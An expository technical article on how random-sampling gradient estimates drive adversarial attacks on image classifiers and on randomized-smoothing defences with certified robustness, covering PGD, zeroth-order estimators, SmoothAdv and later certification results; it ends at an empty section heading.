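# Gradient Estimation by Random Sampling in Adversarial Attacks and Defences

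## How an average over noisy copies of an input becomes a gradient

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that causes the model to make a mistake. The usual examples involve image classifiers. *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) shows a photograph of a hog that a standard network labels an airliner after a slight change to its pixels. Researchers build such attacks to find out how fragile a model is, and often use the results in training to make it less fragile.

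Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss, a list of numbers that gives how fast the model's error grows as each pixel value changes. Changing each pixel in the direction its entry indicates raises the error. This works badly if the attacker cannot see inside the model, if the model adds randomness, or if the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the loss behaves nearby. A common remedy for all three problems is to perturb the input at random many times and average the results. This average is the gradient of a slightly different function, and the number of samples it requires depends heavily on what the attacker is able to average.

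### The attack with an exact gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a probability for each class. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, $d = 3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$. The loss $f(x)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Usually it is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, whereas an attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by changing the input. Starting from a clean input $x$ (the original, which the model classifies correctly), the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

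$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} f(x+\delta).$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm it caps the change to any single pixel value, and under the $\ell_2$ norm it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The cheapest attempt at this problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x))$. The sign comes from the norm. If $f$ were linear, a perturbation would raise it by $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker choose each coordinate separately, so the best choice pushes every coordinate to its limit, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. (Under $\ell_2$ the same argument gives the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\epsilon$.) Since the loss is not linear, it pays to take many small steps and look again after each one. That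 is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test of robustness:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the current adversarial point, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed region. For $\ell_\infty$, the projection clips each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its clean value. The attack increases the loss, but it is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.

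PGD is hard to beat when the attacker can compute the model's gradients. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers, even though separate runs ended far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. The conjecture covers only the loss of the model whose gradients the attacker computes.

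On other models PGD-style attacks do much worse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that the iterated sign step is greedy: it drops into a poor local maximum peculiar to the network under attack, and the resulting image then fails to fool a different network. Their momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla f(x_t)}{\|\nabla f(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

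where the decay factor $\mu$ sets how long old gradients count, and the division by the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values) stops iterations with large gradients from swamping the others. With $\mu = 0$ the method is iterated FGSM again. Both versions fooled the network they were built on, Inception v3, every time. Against a second network, Inception v4, the same images succeeded 22.8% of the time without momentum and 48.8% with it.

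Momentum averages gradients over the points an attack has passed through. Random sampling averages them over noisy copies of the input instead.

### The smoothed loss and its gradient

Let $u$ be a vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean zero and variance one. The smoothed loss at a point $x$ (any point, though in an attack usually the current adversarial point) is

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\sigma u)],$$

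the average loss over noisy copies of $x$. The smoothing width $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. What this blurs is the loss as a function of the input. The image itself gets grain.

There are two ways to differentiate $f_\sigma$. The easy one is to notice that moving $x$ a little moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the derivative can go inside the average:

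$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x+\sigma u)].$$

In gradient averaging, an attacker with access to the model samples noise, computes the exact gradient at each noisy copy of the input and takes the mean. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists this method as the pathwise estimator, along with half a dozen other names from fields that developed it independently.

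The other way needs no derivative of $f$ at all. Write $z = x + \sigma u$ for the noisy copy. Its probability density is $p_x(z) \propto \exp(-\|z-x\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the smoothed loss is the integral $\int f(z)\,p_x(z)\,dz$. Now $x$ appears only in the density, so that is the only thing to differentiate. The log-derivative trick rewrites the derivative of a density as the density times the derivative of its logarithm, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the integral back into an average over samples:

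$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,p_x(z)\,\nabla_x \log p_x(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z)\,\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\sigma u)\,u].$$

The estimator multiplies each noise vector by the loss at the corresponding noisy copy and averages the results. Noise that raised the loss gets a larger weight than noise that lowered it, so the average tends to point toward higher loss. The estimator is called value-based, or zeroth-order, because it uses only the model's outputs.

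For a function that is smooth enough, the two expressions are equal, a result known as Stein's lemma. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives both in a single line for classifiers that average their predictions over Gaussian noise, a defence known as randomized smoothing. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses the log-derivative route for its NES attack on models that reveal only output probabilities.

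Taken literally, the value-based formula is terrible for small $\sigma$. All the sampled losses are then close to $f(x)$, and the estimate consists mostly of the term $f(x)\,u/\sigma$, which averages to zero in the long run but has expected squared length $f(x)^2 d/\sigma^2$ on any single draw. The cure is to subtract something that does not change the mean. Since $\mathbb{E}[u]=0$, any constant will do, and $f(x)$ is the natural one. With $q$ sampled directions this gives the one-sided estimator

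$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i .$$

Using each noise vector together with its mirror image gives the antithetic, or two-point, estimator

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i .$$

The one-sided version uses $q+1$ queries (requests to the model for its output on one input) and the two-point version uses $2q$. Both have the same mean, $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$, but they differ in how noisy they are. Curvature raises or lowers the loss equally at $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$, so its effect cancels in the two-point difference but remains in the one-sided difference, where it is multiplied by a random vector and adds noise.

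Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, measured how much this matters by running PGD with estimated gradients on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs, aiming each at its least likely class. The two-point attacks succeeded on every image at $\sigma$ = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, with a median of roughly 14,000 to 20,000 queries. A one-sided attack succeeded on 9.88% of images at 0.01, 91.59% at 0.001 and 99.89% at 0.0001, where it needed 10,244 queries. One-sided estimates therefore need fewer queries once the attacker has found the right $\sigma$. Gaussian, uniform and coin-flip perturbations performed about equally.

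Research on adversarial examples borrowed these estimators from earlier work on optimization. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes a two-point estimator that perturbs all coordinates at once. Each estimate takes two measurements whatever the dimension, compared with $2d$ for ordinary two-sided finite differences. Its applications at the time included timing traffic signals in a simulation of part of Manhattan. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, used only one measurement. They showed that the mean of $(d/r)\,f(x+ru)\,u$, with $u$ now uniform on the unit sphere, is the gradient of $f$ averaged over a ball of radius $r$, even if $f$ is not differentiable. The Gaussian version and its error bounds come from Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex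 functions*, which appeared in its final form under the same title as Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017).

### A step that the gradient misses

A step function that is 0 below zero and 1 from zero upward shows why differentiability matters. At $x=-0.5$ the function is flat, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in, although the jump is half a unit away.

Smoothing fixes this by replacing the function with the probability that a noisy copy lands beyond the jump, $f_\sigma(x)=\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Its derivative is $\varphi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The last column of the table below uses a slightly different function, which falls back to 0 at $x=3$.

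| Smoothing width σ | Share of samples beyond the jump at 0 | Smoothed gradient, single step | Smoothed gradient, step that ends at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.000015 | 0.000015 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With $\sigma=0.1$ the smoothed gradient is positive, but only about one sample in 3.5 million crosses the jump, so an estimate from any realistic number of samples is exactly zero. The slope is largest when $\sigma$ equals the distance to the jump, here 0.5, and falls to a sixth of that at $\sigma=5$. If the jump were the only feature, the sign would still be easy to recover at $\sigma=5$, because many samples cross it. But real losses have other features within reach of wide noise, and these also affect the estimate. The drop at $x=3$ has no effect at $\sigma=0.5$, but at $\sigma=5$ it cancels nearly four-fifths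 of the remaining slope.

Gradient averaging fails on this function at every noise width because each sampled gradient is zero, and so the mean is zero too. Stein's lemma does not apply across a jump, and only the value-based estimator has the right mean. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) works out this contrast for robot simulators with hard contacts. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the lemma apply again but doesn't help much in practice, an effect the same paper calls empirical bias. Suppose the ramp is 0.001 wide, so that its slope is 1,000. At $\sigma=0.5$, about one sample in 2,000 lands on it. An average of 50 gradients is then exactly zero about 98% of the time, and when one sample lands on the ramp, the estimate is about 40 times too large.

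Averaging gradients is usually safe for an ordinary neural network because its loss is continuous. The predicted label, however, is a step function of the input, so an attacker who sees only the label faces the same situation as in the table, but in many more dimensions.

### The price of dimension

Many dimensions are where value-based estimates get expensive. Suppose $\sigma$ is small enough that the loss is nearly linear over the samples, and write $g$ for the true gradient. Each difference quotient is then $g\cdot u_i$, and the estimate becomes

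$$\hat g = \frac1q\sum_{i=1}^q (g\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

Its mean is $g$, as it should be. Its length is another matter. For one Gaussian direction, $\mathbb{E}\,[(g\cdot u)^2\|u\|^2] = (d+2)\|g\|^2$: the coordinate along $g$ contributes the fourth moment of a Gaussian, which is 3, and each of the other $d-1$ coordinates contributes 1. Averaging $q$ independent directions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{q+d+1}{q}\,\|g\|^2 .$$

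The cosine similarity between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths: 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones. The inner product of $\hat g$ and $g$ averages $\|g\|^2$, so the cosine is about

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d+1}} .$$

The error formula in *An Educated Guess* (2026), a study of how to choose probe directions, gives the same result when the probes are Gaussian. For $q=50$ and $d=150{,}528$, the cosine is 0.018, and the error in the estimate is about 55 times as long as the gradient. Making the directions orthogonal, so that none repeats part of another, barely helps while $q$ is far below $d$. *QEBA* (2020), an attack that uses only labels, has an expected cosine of around 0.02 from 100 orthogonal directions in the same number of dimensions. The cosine is low because 50 directions span only 50 dimensions, and a random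 50-dimensional subspace of a 150,528-dimensional space contains almost none of any given vector. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 50,000 directions.

Attacks built on this estimate can work because its small bias toward the right direction accumulates over many steps, while independent errors partly cancel. With a cosine of 0.018 and gradient entries of roughly equal size, a sign step moves about 50.7% of the pixel values the right way, which is some 2,000 more right than wrong. Hayes's attacks succeeded on images with 268,203 values each, but they needed many queries. Nesterov and Spokoiny prove a matching result for convex functions, that random search that uses only function values needs at most about $d$ times as many iterations as a gradient method.

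Gradient averaging does not have this problem. Each sample is a full vector of $d$ numbers, whereas a query to a hidden model yields one number per direction. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, a single sampled gradient already has cosine 1 with the true one. For larger $\sigma$ the samples differ from each other, but their total variance cannot exceed the square of the steepest slope of the loss. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* notes that this bound is independent of dimension. Nesterov recalls that automatic differentiation computes all $d$ derivatives with at most four times the computation needed to evaluate the function once. An attacker who can average gradients therefore needs only a handful of samples and uses them to change which function the attack maximizes, while an attacker limited to values needs most of the samples to estimate the direction of ascent.

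Dimension affects the smoothing width in either case. Noise that changes each pixel value by only $\sigma$ has total length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so at $\sigma=0.01$ a noisy copy of a 224×224 image lies almost 4 units from the original. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the smoothed gradient can differ from the ordinary one by up to $L\sigma\sqrt d$. This bound follows directly from the gradient-averaging formula and is much tighter than the one Nesterov derives from function values, which grows like $d^{3/2}$.

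### Where to sample

Methods in this family differ in what they average (exact gradients, output scores or labels alone), where they centre the samples, how widely they spread them, and whether they favour a direction when sampling. The centre is often the current adversarial point, but the derivation doesn't require this. The spread is set by $\sigma$, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as in the step example.

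Of these choices, favouring a direction distorts the estimate most. If the sampled directions have covariance $C=\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$, the small-$\sigma$ value-based estimate has mean $Cg$ instead of $g$. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) therefore bases its analysis on the condition that $C$ is a multiple of the identity, which fails when the samples favour a direction. Even then, the average estimate does not point downhill, because $g\cdot Cg$ is never negative for a covariance matrix. But it can be almost perpendicular to the gradient if the samples have little variance along the directions that make up most of the gradient.

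*Prior Convictions* (2018) shows that random probing is close to the best possible method when the gradient is a completely unknown vector. It also points out that the gradient in an attack is not completely unknown because, for example, gradients at successive steps are strongly correlated. An attacker who already has a direction with cosine 0.3 to the gradient is starting with an estimate more than 16 times better aligned than the one from 50 random queries, which has cosine 0.018.

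An attack exploits when it samples close to a direction or point it already favours, and explores when it samples widely enough to find directions that the current gradient does not show. In the step example, $\sigma=0.1$ gives nearly pure exploitation, but there is nothing useful near that point to exploit. Some optimisation algorithms alternate between exploring and exploiting. Flaxman and colleagues instead describe their algorithm as exploring a little in every round, which is also true of any attack that adds noise at each step. The smoothing width $\sigma$ controls how far the samples go, and a separate concentration $\kappa$ can control how tightly they cluster around a chosen direction, with $\kappa=0$ meaning no preference. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, gradient averaging around the current adversarial point returns the ordinary gradient there, and the signed, projected step becomes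 the PGD step again. A value-based attack has the same limit only if the number of directions also grows far beyond $d$.

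## Attacking and training classifiers that average over noise

Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial attacks by running an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returning the most common class. An attack on this smoothed classifier targets the smoothed function itself, whereas in an attack on an ordinary network the smoothed loss only approximates the function the attacker wants to increase. The defender has also already chosen the noise level $\sigma$.

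Randomized smoothing comes with a proof that adding noise helps, unlike many defences that add noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses, after two earlier papers had proved looser versions.

### The certificate

Let $h(x)$ be the class that the ordinary network, called the base classifier, assigns to $x$. The smoothed classifier returns

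$$\arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\,(h(x+\sigma u)=c),$$

the class with the largest share of the noisy copies. Write $p_A$ for that share and $p_B$ for the share of the runner-up. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ undo the Gaussian cumulative distribution $\Phi$, turning a share back into a number of standard deviations. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ length is below

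$$R=\sigma\,\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the base classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies "hog" and 10% "airliner". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)=0.84$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, so the certified radius is $R=0.25\times 2.12=0.53$. An attacker could change one pixel value by 135 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 4 levels each, without changing the smoothed classifier's label from "hog". On a 224×224 image, the noise vector has a length of about 194, or about 365 times the certified radius.

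The proof is based on the worst base classifier consistent with the two shares. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The hog share falls fastest if the boundary of the hog region is a plane perpendicular to $\delta$, in which case the share drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. By the same argument, the airliner share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. In the example, these two bounds meet at 41% when $\|\delta\|=0.53$, so "hog" stays ahead for any smaller perturbation. Along the line from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, this worst classifier is a step function and its smoothed version is again the curve $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, so the bounds don't depend on the number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same two shares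 whose smoothed version changes its answer.

Salman and colleagues derive the same bound from the value-based formula for the gradient. In a unit direction $v$, the share $p$ of a class changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\,(u\cdot v)]/\sigma$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 on the noisy copies that belong to the class and 0 on the others. For a given $p$, the rate is largest when those copies are the ones farthest along $v$, and it then equals $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$. This limit holds for any network and never exceeds about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Adding it up along the path of the perturbation gives the certificate. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certified robustness does for security, still ranks this kind of certificate as the best performing of those based on smoothing.

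Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by counting how the network classifies noisy copies of the input. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that fails at most 0.1% of the time. It then sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, which keeps the certificate valid but can make the radius smaller than necessary. In the example, the radius shrinks from 0.53 to 0.42. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Prediction without a certificate took only about 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

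The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images well. Networks trained on clean photographs usually do not, because at moderate $\sigma$ the noisy images hardly overlap with the training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their network on images with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$.

### The log of an average and the average of logs

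No attack within the certified radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer, apart from the 0.1% of certificates that may be wrong. An attacker can still bring the vote close to even and make the model abstain. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond the radius, so testing the classifier there requires an attack.

The obvious difficulty is that each vote is a step function of the input. Salman and colleagues replace the votes with the probabilities the network outputs. Let $F(x)$ be the probability on the correct class. Their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for the point $x'$ within the perturbation budget that maximizes

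$$-\log\, \mathbb{E}\,[F(x'+\sigma u)],$$

the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction. Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried an objective that looks almost the same,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[-\log F(x'+\sigma u)],$$

which is the smoothed loss of the base classifier. Only the order of the logarithm and the average differs.

A small example shows why the order of averaging and taking logs matters. There are two classes and ten noisy copies, each with probability 0.6 on the correct class. One perturbation lowers this probability to 0.000001 for a single copy and leaves the rest unchanged. Another lowers it to 0.4 for all ten. With the average of logs, the first raises the loss by 1.33 and the second by only 0.41, so maximising the smoothed loss favours the first. But the first leaves nine of the ten votes correct, while the second flips them all. With the log of the average, the increases are 0.11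 and 0.41, which correctly ranks the second perturbation as stronger. The logarithm is unbounded below, so a few copies with probabilities near zero can dominate the average of logs, even though each copy has only one vote.

The same difference appears in the gradients. Write $F_i$ for the probability on the $i$-th noisy copy and $\ell_i=-\log F_i$ for its loss. Then

$$\nabla\left(-\log \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_i\right)=\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\nabla \ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{F_i}{\sum_j F_j}.$$

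This is gradient averaging with unequal weights. A copy that the network already gets badly wrong has a weight near zero, so the gradient comes mostly from the copies it still classifies correctly. The smoothed loss gives every copy weight $1/m$, so the attack keeps trying to increase the loss on copies that are already misclassified.

Cohen and colleagues ran their version with 1,000 noise samples at each of 20 steps, and said in the same appendix that its objective was not the one an attacker really wants. Salman and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that attacks using the average of logs work poorly. They describe such an attack as searching for an adversarial example of the base classifier that survives noise, which is different from an input that the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

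### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Neither objective's gradient can be computed exactly, since both objectives average over all possible noise. SmoothAdv draws $m$ noise vectors, replaces the true mean with the sample mean, and differentiates the result. This gives the plug-in estimator, the weighted sum above. It is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample mean is not the logarithm of the true mean. With $m=1$, the single weight is 1, and the estimator is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average negative log. As $m$ grows, the objective it follows decreases toward the negative log of the average. The number of samples therefore determines which objective the attack optimises as well as how noisy its steps are.

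The experiments of Salman and colleagues fit this. They attacked Cohen and colleagues' models for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, using 20 steps and up to 128 samples per step. With one sample per step, SmoothAdv did worse than plain PGD, which attacks the base classifier and ignores the noise. SmoothAdv grew stronger as the number of samples $m$ increased, but they saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128.

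The other estimator drops the logarithm, which does not change the optimum, and lowers $\mathbb{E}[F(x'+\sigma u)]$ directly with the value-based formula, averaging $F(x'+\sigma u_i)\,u_i/\sigma$ over the $m$ samples. Salman and colleagues found this Stein estimator "quite weak" at every sample size they tried, with models keeping clearly more of their accuracy than under the plug-in attack. They suspected that its variance was too high but did not test this. In theory it is the better estimator, because it is unbiased, saves the memory that backpropagation uses, and can attack the actual vote instead of a soft approximation.

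A rough calculation supports them. On CIFAR-10 $d=3{,}072$, so with $m=128$ the random part of the estimate is at least about $p\sqrt{d/m}/\sigma=4.9\,p/\sigma$ long, where $p$ is the average probability on the correct class. The true gradient is at most $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$ long, by the bound behind the certificate. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore at most 0.16 at $p=0.5$, and at most 0.04 at $p=0.9$, a typical starting point for an attack. For a 224×224 photograph, the limit at $p=0.5$ is 0.02. The noise width $\sigma$ cancels in these ratios, so changing it would not help.

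Part of the weakness was avoidable, because the formula as Salman and colleagues write it subtracts no baseline. Subtracting the mean of $F$ would roughly triple the cosine at $p=0.9$ for a hard classifier. Skipping backpropagation also frees some computation for extra samples, but a gradient takes no more than about four times as much computation as a function value, so the extra samples can at best double the cosine. At these sample sizes, a biased estimate with low variance is much better.

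### Training against the attack

Salman and colleagues wanted the attack mainly for training. In ordinary adversarial training, each step perturbs the training images to raise the model's loss and then updates the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Their version does this for the smoothed classifier:

1. For each training image, draw $m$ noise vectors.
2. Starting from the clean input, take a few attack steps, estimating each gradient with the plug-in formula and the same $m$ noise vectors every time.
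3. Add those same vectors to the finished adversarial point, and train the base classifier on the $m$ noisy copies with the correct label.

Reusing the same noise vectors at every step is meant to stabilize the attack, because fresh noise would change the function the attack is climbing. The perturbation budget grows from zero over the first ten passes through the data. The attack is either PGD, which searches for the worst adversarial example within the budget, or DDN, which searches for the nearest one.

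Each sample requires another run of the network, so training used far fewer samples than evaluation. On CIFAR-10, it used 1, 2, 4 or 8. More samples tended to give higher certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the computation required limited training to one sample, with one step of PGD or two of DDN.

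With one sample, though, the log of the average equals the average of the logs, so the distinction that makes SmoothAdv a strong attack at evaluation doesn't contribute to the ImageNet results. In training, the place where the attack measures its gradients seems to matter. On CIFAR-10, again with one sample, Salman and colleagues compared their method with a variant that attacks the base classifier on the clean image and adds noise only afterwards. Measuring the gradient on the noisy copy gave models with higher certified accuracy overall.

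Adversarial training makes the base classifier vote more consistently under noise, which raises $p_A$ and therefore certified accuracy. It provides no guarantee by itself, and the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues is unchanged. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 127/255 (about 0.5), from 19% to 28% at radius 2, and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and to 63% with pre-training and extra unlabelled images. The new models' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is their worst case under attack, was higher than the accuracy the earlier models kept under an actual attack.

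### Certified accuracy since 2019

Most of the progress since then has come from removing the noise from the copies before classifying them. With a denoiser in front of it, the base classifier can be a large network trained on ordinary photographs. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues took the denoiser from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They picked the stage of the generation process whose noise level matches $\sigma$ and removed all the noise in a single step.

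Denoising in a single step leaves errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) write the cleaned image as the original plus $\sigma$ times the difference between the true noise and the denoiser's guess. At large $\sigma$, the classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. They address this with a method related to SmoothAdv. They draw a noise vector, adjust it by gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the result.

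| Method | ImageNet certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | At radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues (2019) | 56% | 28% |
| Diffusion denoising with fine-tuning (2022) | 68% | 39% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 40% |

The last row uses 100 test images, so the 74% figure has a standard error of more than 4 points, and the one-point lead at radius 2 amounts to one image. The longer trend is clear enough, and it comes largely from bigger networks. The 2019 base classifier was a ResNet-50, while the 2025 system combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million. Every row uses the same certificate, so the trend does not come from a better theorem.

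The older approach, SmoothAdv, holds up better on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, it scores 74.9% at radius 0.25, against 69.6% for their own method, and the two are about level at 0.5. Their method leads from 0.75 upward.

The main alternative to smoothing is to limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network almost entirely from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. The gap between the top two outputs then gives a certified radius that holds with certainty, after one run and without sampling. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had under 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* scales to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1.

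Other work tries to keep smoothing while avoiding the heavy computation of sampling. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network near the input by a linear function, work out how Gaussian noise would spread through it, and sample from the resulting distribution over class probabilities. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary certification, and they report higher certified accuracy. Their accuracy figures are hard to compare with the others because their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error of the approximation itself. They derive the approximation for small noise, but at $\sigma=0.25$ the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97.

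### Very little noise and very much

As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the weights $w_i$ become equal, and SmoothAdv with PGD steps becomes PGD on the base classifier, as plain gradient averaging does.

The certificate also vanishes when the noise is small, because errors become too rare to count. Small noise would do no harm if the defender knew $p_A$ exactly. For a linear classifier, for example, Cohen and colleagues show that the formula returns the true distance to the decision boundary at every $\sigma$. But to certify a distance of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.05$, the defender would have to show that $p_A$ is within about $10^{-23}$ of 1, which would take around $10^{24}$ noisy copies with no errors. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius the defender can certify at this $\sigma$ is 0.19, and this limit shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$.

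Too much noise destroys the information needed to classify an image. The ImageNet models of Cohen and colleagues classify 67% of unperturbed images correctly at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1, though only the $\sigma=1$ model certifies any images at radius 2. Denoising delays this loss but can't prevent it. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, derive the optimal denoiser for data that form two Gaussian clusters. As $\sigma$ goes to infinity, its estimate of the clean input approaches the midpoint between the clusters, whatever the input. Even for a linear classifier, whose decisions smoothing leaves unchanged at any $\sigma$, too much noise brings $p_A$ so close to one half that no realistic number of votes can determine the majority class.

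Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the $\sigma$ giving the largest certified radius varies widely across CIFAR-10 images. They use a second smoothed classifier to set $\sigma$ for each input. The guarantee holds as long as $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region, so they also certify the choice of $\sigma$ and report the smaller of the two radii. This takes about 60% more time than standard smoothing.

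On ImageNet, the model that chooses $\sigma$ per image certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. A diffusion-denoised model with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5 certifies 64.4% at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2. With $\sigma$ fixed at 1, it certifies 47.8% and 24.0%. Choosing $\sigma$ per image therefore gives one model that does reasonably well at both radii, though at each radius one of the fixed-$\sigma$ models does better.

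### Perturbations with a limit on each pixel

Everything so far limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, an attack can change each of the $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$, giving a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt d$. An $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $R$ therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to size $R/\sqrt d$.

This still gives useful results for small budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at this budget, up from the previous best of 63.8%. On ImageNet, even a budget of 1/255 requires a radius of about 1.5, and they certified 38.2%. A budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 12. Because the certified radius cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$, $\sigma$ would have to be greater than 3, and $\sigma=1$ already reduces accuracy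 on unperturbed images to 44%.

If the defender uses Gaussian noise and knows only the class shares, no conversion can do better than dividing by $\sqrt d$, which Salman and colleagues call naive. The tightness theorem applies to every perturbation longer than $R$, including one that changes each pixel value by slightly more than $R/\sqrt d$. For each such perturbation, some base classifier with the same shares gives a different answer. Doing better requires another noise distribution or more knowledge of the network.

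Higher resolution does not increase the certified change per pixel. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a classifier first averages each 2×2 block of pixels, doubling the height and width of the image allows twice the noise and doubles the certified $\ell_2$ radius. But the certified change per pixel is that radius divided by $\sqrt d$, which also doubles.

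## Estimating gradients from output scores alone

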